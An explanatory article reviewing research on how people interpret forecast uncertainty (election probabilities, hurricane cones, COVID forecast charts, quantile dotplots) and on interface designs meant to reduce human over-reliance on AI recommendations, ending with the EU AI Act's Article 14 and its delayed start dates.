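Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), tested how people interpret forecasts of vote share and forecasts of the chance of winning. They asked 4,151 Americans to imagine a Senate race in which Candidate A shared their views. Some people saw A's expected vote share, some saw A's chance of winning and some saw both. The vote shares ran from 45% to 55%, and the matching chances from 13% to 87%. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who saw only the chance of winning were 0.07 more certain who would win than people who saw only the vote share. The table shows the average answers for the most favourable forecast.

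| | Saw 55% of the vote | Saw an 87% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share they expected | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Chance of winning they gave | 59.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% chance of winning expected a landslide. Some had confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Among everyone who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within a point of it. But if 8.6% of the people who saw "87%" had copied it, this would account for less than 3 points of the 8-point gap in average expected vote share. The 87 may also have acted as an anchor that pulled up other people's estimates.

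#### What the "±2" meant

Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* gives the wording as "55% of the vote, ±2" and describes this as equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. If the ±2 were a 95% margin for the election result, the standard deviation would be about 1 percentage point, and a candidate at 55% would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing, rather than 13%.

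Westwood and colleagues simulated 20 polls. The two figures differ because the ±2 is a 95% margin for the polls' average, while the 87% comes from the spread between individual polls, which must have been about 4.4 points. Dividing 4.4 by √20 and multiplying by about 2.1 gives the ±2. A 95% margin consistent with an 87% chance would have been about ±9.

This error probably didn't affect people's answers, because those who saw the margin answered much like those who didn't. But it does affect which answer counts as correct. People who saw the vote share gave an average answer of 59.6%, which is 27 points too low if the right answer is 87%, and about 40 points too low if the right answer is the one based on the ±2 margin. People who saw a vote share without a margin had no way to work out the chance.

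#### Were people too confident?

Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment found people underconfident, because those who saw an 87% chance of winning estimated it at only about 70%. Messing replied that the paper compared their confidence with that of people who saw vote shares, and that its claim didn't depend on anyone being overconfident. Pew Research Center also notes that the study doesn't show that people overestimate a candidate's chance of winning.

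Showing people a probability of winning made their estimates of that chance more accurate but their estimates of the vote share less accurate. Calling this simply over-reliance would be misleading, because people gave the stated probability too little weight when they estimated the chance of winning.

The claim about turnout is weaker. About 93% of people in the first experiment said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. The researchers therefore ran a game with 1,171 other people, who could pay $1 in each of five rounds to vote for their team. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a randomly chosen vote share and a randomly chosen chance of winning.

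People voted 3.4 percentage points less often when the chance of winning was 20 points from even than when it was even, and 6.9 points less often when it was 40 points from even. The vote share had no detectable effect, perhaps partly because it never went more than 10 points from even, while the chance of winning could go much further.

In this game, voting less was usually the better choice. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so a $1 vote paid off only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. A real voter may also care about civic duty or how the result affects millions of other people. The game shows that a probability can change people's behavior, but it can't show whether forecasts kept anyone at home in 2016, which the researchers suggest may have happened.

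#### A real forecast in France

Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, repeated the comparison with a real forecast. Just before the 2022 French presidential election, they tested three versions of *The Economist*'s forecast on 2,934 people. One gave each candidate's expected vote share, another gave the chance of reaching the second round, and a third described that chance in words. Participants saw one, two, all three or none of these versions.

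People who saw no forecast tended to overestimate the candidates' vote shares. Seeing only the forecast vote shares lowered estimates of Emmanuel Macron's share by almost 5 points, which made them more accurate. Seeing only the probabilities raised them by a similar amount and made them less accurate. The probabilities also widened the range of results that people thought possible for three of the five candidates, so they didn't make people more certain in every sense.

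People who saw both the vote shares and the probabilities were better at naming the two candidates who would reach the second round, and answered faster. Neither set of numbers helped significantly on its own, and describing the forecast in words made little difference. Forecasters who want readers to know both who is likely to win and by how much therefore have good reason to publish both sets of numbers.

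### The hurricane cone

People can similarly mistake uncertainty for size when they read a map. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty", which starts at a storm's current position and widens along its predicted path because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. Forecasters base the cone's width on their errors over the previous five years, so that the centre of the storm has about a 66% chance of staying inside. The cone does not show the storm's size.

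Danger can extend beyond a storm's forecast cone. The storm's centre leaves the cone about a third of the time, and wind and floods can reach places the centre never does. A family just outside the cone may therefore be in nearly as much danger as one just inside it.

In Padilla and colleagues' model of how people make decisions with charts, salient features attract attention involuntarily, and the cone's border is one of its most salient features. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested whether the border misleads people. They showed about 180 students either a cone or a set of lines for tracks the storm might take, with a red dot marking an oil rig. They told the students the storm's starting size or wind speed and asked them to estimate that size or speed if the storm hit the rig.

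At the centre of the forecast path, students who saw the cone expected the storm to grow more than those who saw tracks did, by 0.69 of a step on a nine-step scale, or a storm about 20% wider. They also expected faster winds. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group said the display showed the storm getting larger, compared with 39% of the track group.

The tracks caused a different mistake, in which people expected more damage at a place because a track passed through it. In a second experiment, 43 students saw tracks and two oil rigs, and chose which rig would suffer more damage. The correct choice was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast. Students chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials when a track passed through it, but in only 12 of 688 when a track passed through the closer rig.

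The lines were only a sample of the paths the storm could take, so a different sample might have missed that rig. The density of lines in an area is a better guide to its risk than whether a line touches a particular spot. The bias persisted in a third experiment that let students answer that the damage would be equal. Tracks are therefore better for showing that a storm's path is uncertain, but someone who finds their house between two lines on the map could feel too safe.

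### When a range looks like a fixed quantity

Mistaking the cone for the storm's size is an example of the *deterministic construal error*, in which people interpret a range of uncertainty as a definite quantity. For example, a forecaster might write "20–26°C" to mean that tomorrow's high will probably fall in that range, but a reader could take 20°C as the overnight low and 26°C as the afternoon high. *Croissant Charts* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by Joslyn and Savelli on showing uncertainty to non-experts, which discusses this error.

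A reader who takes the forecast range as the night's low and the day's high misses the uncertainty completely. Widening the range to 16–30°C wouldn't help, because the reader would then expect a cold night and a hot day.

Other readers understand that a range expresses uncertainty but pay little attention to its confidence level. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study in which software developers gave equally wide ranges for how long tasks would take, whether the researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. A 90% range should be much wider than a 50% one, so many readers may take a label such as "90% interval" to mean little more than "roughly".

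These misreadings matter because ranges are common. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* cites a survey in which 84% of COVID-19 forecast charts showed uncertainty. It also cites several studies in which people, including experts, misread standard displays such as 95% confidence intervals.

There is still good reason to include a range in a forecast. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* also describes experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted weather and climate forecasts more when they came with a range than when they gave a single number. People know the weather is hard to predict, so an exact figure can seem too good to be true.

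### Several forecasts in one chart

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups published forecasts of deaths in the United States. A chart can show each forecast as its own line, or combine them into an average with a shaded range. Separate lines show how much the forecasters disagree, but a chart with 40 lines is hard to read.

*Striking a Balance* (2024) tested displays between these extremes in two experiments with 695 and 389 people. Each person saw five charts of real COVID-19 forecasts but wasn't told which disease they showed. They clicked on the number of deaths they expected four weeks later and on the highest and lowest numbers they thought possible. They then saw the actual number and rated how surprised they were.

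The most successful display had eight lines. The researchers sorted the forecasts into eight groups by their predictions for the final week and showed one forecast from each group. People who saw these eight made predictions closer to the actual number than people who saw every forecast, by about 16% in the first experiment and 11% in the second. They were also less surprised, by about 9 points out of 100. The second experiment is better evidence because in the first, the researchers tested the eight-line chart seven weeks after the others, on a younger group.

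People who saw only the average chose a much narrower range of possible outcomes than people who saw eight separate lines, and the actual number fell outside their range more often. It also fell outside more often when people saw a shaded band instead of separate lines, though they chose ranges about as wide with both displays.

The advantage of showing eight lines may depend on how accurate the forecasts are. Each group gets one line, whether it contains a dozen forecasts or a single outlier, so unusual forecasts become more prominent. This helps when most forecasters are wrong, and the researchers classed the actual outcome as in line with the forecasts in only one of the five charts. The eight-line display might do less well when the majority is usually right.

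People's trust was a poor guide to which charts helped them. In the first experiment, the most trusted chart summarised each week's forecasts as a shape, and people who used it were more surprised by the outcome than people who saw a line for every forecast. In the second, people least trusted a chart that joined similar forecasts into branching paths, but it led them to choose wider ranges, which contained the actual number more often.

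### Dots and animations

Instead of plotting forecasts from many groups, a designer can turn a single forecast into a set of equally likely outcomes. A *quantile dotplot* does this with dots. For the bus in the first table, it would work as follows:

1. Divide the possible arrival times into 20 slices, each with a 5% chance of containing the actual arrival. The slices are narrow around 10 minutes, where an arrival is most likely, and wide at the extremes.
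2. Put one dot at the middle of each slice, so that the bus is equally likely to arrive before or after the dot within that slice.
3. Place the dots along a time axis, and stack those that are close together.

A rider can estimate the chance that the bus will come in less than 7 minutes by counting the dots to the left of 7. Three of the 20 dots are there, so the chance is about 15% (the exact figure is 16%). With an ordinary bell curve, the rider would have to judge what share of the area under the curve lies to the left of 7, which is much harder.

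Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When(ish) is My Bus?*, designed dotplots for phone screens. In their experiment, people's estimates of a probability varied about 1.15 times as much with smooth curves as with dotplots, so the dotplots were a fairly small improvement.

An animated version, the *hypothetical outcome plot*, shows one possible outcome at a time. In the first frame the bus might arrive after 9 minutes, in the second after 12, and in the third after 6. The computer draws each outcome at random from the forecast, so likely times appear more often. *Striking a Balance* cites several studies in which these animations improved the public's judgements about probabilities.

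An animation makes it hard to mistake a range for a fixed quantity, because the outcome keeps changing. But it takes time to watch, and a small number of frames can give a misleading estimate. If a bus has an 84% chance of arriving after 7 minutes, someone who estimates that chance by counting 20 random frames will typically be off by about 8 percentage points. A dotplot avoids this sampling error because its dots are evenly spaced in probability rather than random.

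### Which formats improve decisions

Someone can read a probability correctly and still act on it badly. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) therefore treats reading a probability and acting on it as separate tasks, and tests dotplots, smooth curves and probability bars on both. The hurricane and COVID-19 experiments measured what people understood or predicted, so they can't show whether people would have made better decisions about leaving home or preparing a hospital.

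The best evidence on decisions comes from an experiment on catching buses. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues had people decide when to leave for a simulated bus, using one of ten displays based on a real app. People earned more if they spent less time waiting at the stop, but had to take a later bus if they missed the first. After each of 40 decisions, they saw when the bus had come.

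People who saw 50-dot plots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw a single number. The payoff of their choices also varied less from one decision to the next, by about 3 points compared with about 7.

A *cumulative curve*, which shows the chance that the bus will have arrived by each minute, worked nearly as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public would find it difficult. Ordinary bell curves, ranges and written probabilities worked less well. The effect of a written probability depended on which one was given. A rider who reads that the bus has an 80% chance of arriving after 5 minutes still doesn't know the chance that it will arrive after 8.

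Practice contributed to these results. With the best displays, people's decisions improved by about 5 points over the session. Regular commuters get similar feedback every day, but people may have to decide whether to flee a hurricane only once or twice in their lives.

The experiment may understate how much riders gain from seeing the uncertainty. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that the experiment's forecasts each had a different average arrival time. So a perfectly rational rider who knew all the forecasts could have identified the right one from the single number alone and made the best choice. The dots helped real people use information that was in principle already available. Outside the experiment, "10 minutes" might be accurate to within a minute on a quiet Sunday and to within ten in rush hour, and the single number doesn't show which.

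#### Choosing the width of a range

A range can also improve decisions if its edge falls in the right place. Fygenson and colleagues had people play a power grid operator during high fire danger. They saw a wind speed forecast, drawn as a line with a shaded range, and decided whether to switch off the power in case the wind exceeded 50 miles an hour and started a fire. In earlier experiments with this kind of task, people were more cautious when the chart showed a 95% range than a 50% range.

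The wind has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the top of a 95% range and a 25% chance of exceeding the top of a 50% range. If people switched off the power whenever the shading crossed the 50-mph line, they would do so at a 2.5% risk of stronger winds with a chart showing the 95% range, but not until the risk reached 25% with a chart showing the 50% range.

The better width depends on the costs. In the version of the task that Fygenson and colleagues used, a correct decision earned 5 cents, switching off cost 2 cents, and leaving the power on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. If *p* is the chance of dangerous wind, the average payoffs in cents are:

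switch off: 5*p* − 2

leave on: 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*

These are equal when *p* is 35%. A person who follows the shading will therefore do much better with a 50% range, which leads them to shut down when *p* reaches 25%, than with a 95% range. A 30% range would match the costs exactly, because the wind has a 35% chance of exceeding its top. If a fire cost far more than a shutdown, a wider range would be better. A designer who knows the costs can choose the range to suit them, but picking 95% out of habit may cause many needless shutdowns.

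Fygenson and colleagues also tested what happens when the chart shows how confident the forecasters are. In their first experiment, with 296 people, a note that confidence was low made people more likely to switch off the power at a 25% risk, and less likely to do so at 50% and 75%. A note that confidence was high had little effect at most levels of risk. In later experiments, showing confidence with symbols and shading had broadly similar effects to text.

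The reaction at 25% is understandable, because a reader who doubts the forecast might think the real risk is above 35%. The reaction at 75% is harder to justify, because even someone who distrusted the forecast enough to lower their estimate to 50% should have switched off the power.

*Uncertain About Uncertainty*, by contrast, found that people were consistently more cautious when forecasters were less confident. Participants allocated resources using dotplots of overnight low temperatures. They also made more cautious choices when the dots were more spread out, and this spread had a larger effect than the forecasters' confidence.

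## Design changes meant to reduce over-reliance

A clear forecast is easier to understand, but people may still accept it without checking. Confidence scores, graded alarms, and rewards combined with feedback can help under some conditions. Designers have also tried changing the steps users take before acting on an output.

The results have been mixed. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that a design change made people better at following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Five found that it made them worse at this, and six found no clear effect.

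### Asking for a judgement first

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the algorithm's should reduce both anchoring and skipped checks. A radiologist who has to record a diagnosis first can't anchor on the AI's answer, and has to look at the scan even if the software flags nothing.

There is little evidence that asking people for their own answer before showing them the algorithm's does much to reduce over-reliance. It made no clear difference in Fogliato's re-arrest experiment and little difference in Pesapane's mammogram experiment. Researchers also routinely ask for a first answer to measure over-reliance, and they still find plenty of it.

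Committing to an answer may also make people hold on to it when they shouldn't. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered picture puzzles alone before seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. These participants were fairly confident on average but got most of the puzzles wrong on their own, so their confidence often wasn't a good reason to keep their answer.

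The main drawback is time, because someone who has to work through every case alone before seeing the software's answer saves no effort by having it. A hospital might reasonably ask for a first judgement only where a mistake would be serious.

### Cognitive forcing

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that makes users think before they accept an output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. It was right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

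In one forcing design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these with designs that showed the suggestion immediately, and with having no AI.

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
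| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't make people more accurate overall. The first two rows imply that when the AI was right, the share of people choosing the right ingredient fell from about 72% to 67%. The drop could be chance, but if real, it would cancel most of the gain on meals the AI got wrong. Even with forcing, people did much worse on those meals than people without AI.

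The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another. People found them more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately, but no more mentally demanding, and didn't trust or like the system significantly less. But a 30-second wait per case would add 25 minutes to a list of 50.

#### Later versions

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave users to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

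That result fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped when they made an error quick to spot. Hiding part of a route makes the user think harder but also makes the route harder to check. Extra effort probably helps only if it leads people to the mistake.

Forcing designs may also be least helpful to the people who need them most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

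Longer outputs give users more to check than a single answer does. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed, another answered questions about how the result would change if a step were different, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered neither.

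The group with the assumption questions over-relied least, but the difference was significant only against the what-if group. Neither workload nor under-reliance differed significantly between the groups. Users rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the group that answered only those over-relied most, so user ratings may be a poor way to choose a prompt.

It is less clear whether the assumption questions were better than no questions. The group that answered them was the most accurate in the raw results but the least accurate in a regression that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The regression reverses the order of all four groups and makes drafts with errors look easier to judge than drafts without them. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong judgements, in which case the regression would support the assumption questions.

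de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested such designs in single sessions. A question that makes someone think on the first day could be just another box to click by the end of the month.

### When a prompt lowers accuracy

Suppose a prompt reduces acceptance of wrong outputs from 70% to 50%, but also reduces acceptance of right outputs from 95% to 88%. If the model is right in a share *m* of yes-or-no cases, then

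accuracy = *m* × (share of right outputs accepted) + (1 − *m*) × (share of wrong outputs rejected)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Without the prompt, users answer correctly in 95% of the cases where the model is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong, so their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82.0%. With the prompt, those rates are 88% and 50%, and overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 80.4%.

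| Model's accuracy | User without the prompt | User with the prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | 72.8% | +3.8 |
| 80% | 82.0% | 80.4% | −1.6 |
| 98% | 93.7% | 87.2% | −6.5 |

The prompt lowers over-reliance by the same amount in every row, but it improves decisions only if the model is right less than about 74% of the time (20 / 27). Above that, the prompt causes more rejections of correct outputs than of wrong ones. By the same calculation, the forcing designs in the meal experiment would have stopped helping once the AI was right about 80% of the time, though that estimate is very rough.

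Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. When the model is right 80% of the time, the prompt stops people from following 4 wrong outputs per 100 cases but leads them to reject 5.6 right ones. This lowers accuracy, but the prompt is still worth using if following a wrong output does more than 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (ignoring the time the prompt takes).

A display can also show the prompt only when the model is less likely to be right. Suppose the 80%-accurate model is right on 95% of one half of its cases and 65% of the other half, and its confidence score shows which half a case belongs to. If the prompt appears only in the less accurate half and has the same effect on acceptance there, overall accuracy rises from 82.0% to 83.2%.

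### Showing information instead of a recommendation

Software can leave out the recommendation and show only the information behind it, so users have no answer to anchor on or accept unchecked. For example, sepsis software could display a patient's rising heart rate and falling blood pressure without advising treatment.

Jovchevski and colleagues note that automation bias tends to be stronger when software recommends specific actions than when it only supports analysis. They describe a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that wasn't on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, while a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The experiment shows how strongly a wrong recommendation can influence people, but not how the pilots would have done with a display that laid out the evidence and left the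 choice to them.

The Colorado child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills is probably the best field evidence for showing a risk score without a recommended action. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when teams saw the score. But no team in the trial saw a recommendation, so the results can't show whether leaving it out helped.

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise called ExtendAI. People making investment decisions gave their own reasoning, and the AI built on it instead of starting with its own recommendation. Participants also used an AI that made recommendations, but ExtendAI fitted better into the way they made decisions. This better fit could make people more likely to use such a tool, but it doesn't mean they would catch more of its mistakes.

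Leaving out a good recommendation can make people less accurate. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people harder picture puzzles. Participants got 24.6% right alone and 53.5–60.5% right when they saw an AI's answer, depending on the display. People who can't solve a puzzle themselves may not gain much from seeing more evidence about it.

In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zhang, one of ExtendAI's creators, found that lay users were especially prone to over-rely on recommendations when decisions were hard. A good recommendation can also help most with those decisions. Showing information without a recommendation therefore seems most suitable when users can interpret the evidence about as well as the model, or have important evidence that the model lacks.

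### Reflection prompts and defeaters

A *reflection prompt* asks users to question an output before acting on it. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", programs that ask users why a system might have given its output, whether another interpretation is possible and what the system may have overlooked. They also discuss *defeaters*, which are specific reasons an output may be wrong.

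Jovchevski and colleagues think *rebutting defeaters*, which present evidence against an output, are better suited to countering automation bias than *undercutting defeaters*, which give a reason to doubt the basis for the output. If loan software labels an applicant high-risk, a rebutting defeater might be that the applicant has paid rent on time for ten years, while an undercutting defeater might be that the applicant's income records are incomplete.

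Defeaters could work in several ways. They remind users that the system can fail, which may reduce excessive trust. They counter selective recall by giving users evidence that conflicts with the output. They also make checking easier, because the contrary evidence is already on the screen.

This is a reasonable argument, but Jovchevski and colleagues don't test it in an experiment. They acknowledge that reflection takes too long for decisions people must make within seconds. Too many defeaters could overload users or push the whole task back onto them. People might also start answering the questions automatically. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the user wrote, which would be harder to click through but would take even longer.

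Like other alarms, defeaters can produce false alarms and misses. Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a defeater appears on 80% of its wrong outputs and 20% of its right ones. Users would see 230 defeaters, only 40 (17%) of them on wrong outputs, so they might learn to ignore defeaters. They might also take the lack of a defeater on the other 10 wrong outputs as a sign that those outputs were correct.

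A prompt can also make users aware of their own behaviour. Welzel and Vincent built a writing program that shows people how closely their text resembles an AI's suggestions. Comments from four students who tried it suggest it made them more aware of what they were reusing. The test was too small to show whether they went on to write differently.

### Training that includes the system's mistakes

Training can correct users' beliefs about how often and where a system fails. Jovchevski and colleagues list training to calibrate trust among the safeguards already used in fields such as medicine and aviation, but they give no evidence of how well it works. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, training about both kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

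Practising on a system's actual mistakes may work better than hearing about them. In Li and Steyvers's study, participants got feedback after each trial and learned within 50 trials to reject most of an overconfident AI's wrong answers. But trainees can't get this practice from ordinary cases if the system rarely fails. At a 2% error rate, 50 cases will contain one error on average and have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none.

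Trainers can add more errors to practice cases, but trainees may then overestimate how often the system fails and reject too many correct outputs, much as Dietvorst's participants avoided a good model after seeing it err. Trainers should give trainees the real error rate and show them what the mistakes have in common. A radiologist who knows that the AI does badly on blurred scans can check those more carefully without doubting all the others.

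The benefits of training may fade. Zhang found that people were more likely to over-rely on an AI after repeated interactions with it, so one training session before they start using a system may not be enough.

### Testing a display before use

The same prompt can help with one model and do harm with another, so an organisation should test a display with its own staff and model. A good test would work like this:

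1. Collect past cases with known outcomes and save the model's output for each one, so that everyone sees the same outputs.
2. Randomly assign staff to displays that differ in only one way, such as whether high scores are red. Add a group without the model to show which mistakes people would make anyway.
3. Include known errors at about the rate staff will encounter at work, and use the model's own mistakes where possible.
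4. Measure decisions on both flagged and unflagged cases. For flagged cases, record how often staff follow right and wrong flags. For unflagged ones, record how many problems staff miss and how long each case waits.
5. Record how long the work takes, and repeat the test after staff have used the display for several weeks.

A display can improve people's decisions about flagged cases while making them less careful with unflagged ones, as seems to have happened in Taib's breast-screening experiment.

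Testing a display at a realistic error rate takes many decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in how often people accept wrong outputs, researchers need about 90 decisions on wrong outputs for each display. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, that means 4,500 decisions per display, and more if the same people or cases appear repeatedly. Researchers can reduce this number by including extra errors and then recalculating overall accuracy for the real error rate. But people may accept wrong outputs more readily when errors are rare, so at least a small trial at the real rate is worth running.

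The AI's error rate can change which display looks best. In the harder puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the AI was right on six of every ten puzzles. The last column of the table below shows what would happen if it were right on nine of every ten and people responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy, AI 60% right | Accuracy, AI 90% right |
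|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 72% |
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% | 77% |

Participants did better with the probabilities when the AI was weaker and with the explanations when it was stronger. But each group had only 20 people and the differences between displays were not statistically significant, so these results don't establish which display is better. Cohen and colleagues also used different models for the two displays. They matched the models' accuracy, but one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

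In Pesapane's experiment, according to AuntMinnieEurope, each radiologist read the same 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. They waited at least a month between sessions so they would remember less. But the rate of planted errors was unrealistically high, and the radiologists went through the three stages in sequence, so it is hard to separate the effect of a display from that of practice.

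### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the article calls automation bias.

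Warnings did little to prevent over-reliance in Skitka's experiments, so awareness alone is a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act makes providers, the companies that supply the systems, mainly responsible for raising awareness of the bias, and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. If a hospital gives its nurses too many patients to check every alert, they may over-rely on the software even if the provider has clearly warned them.

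The analysis also examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of something. A provider could show that its users had read a warning, but testing the display with users would give better evidence that they can catch errors. Article 14 sets no limit on how often users may follow wrong outputs.

These requirements don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

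The delay came partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, so providers still had no official standard for meeting Article 14.
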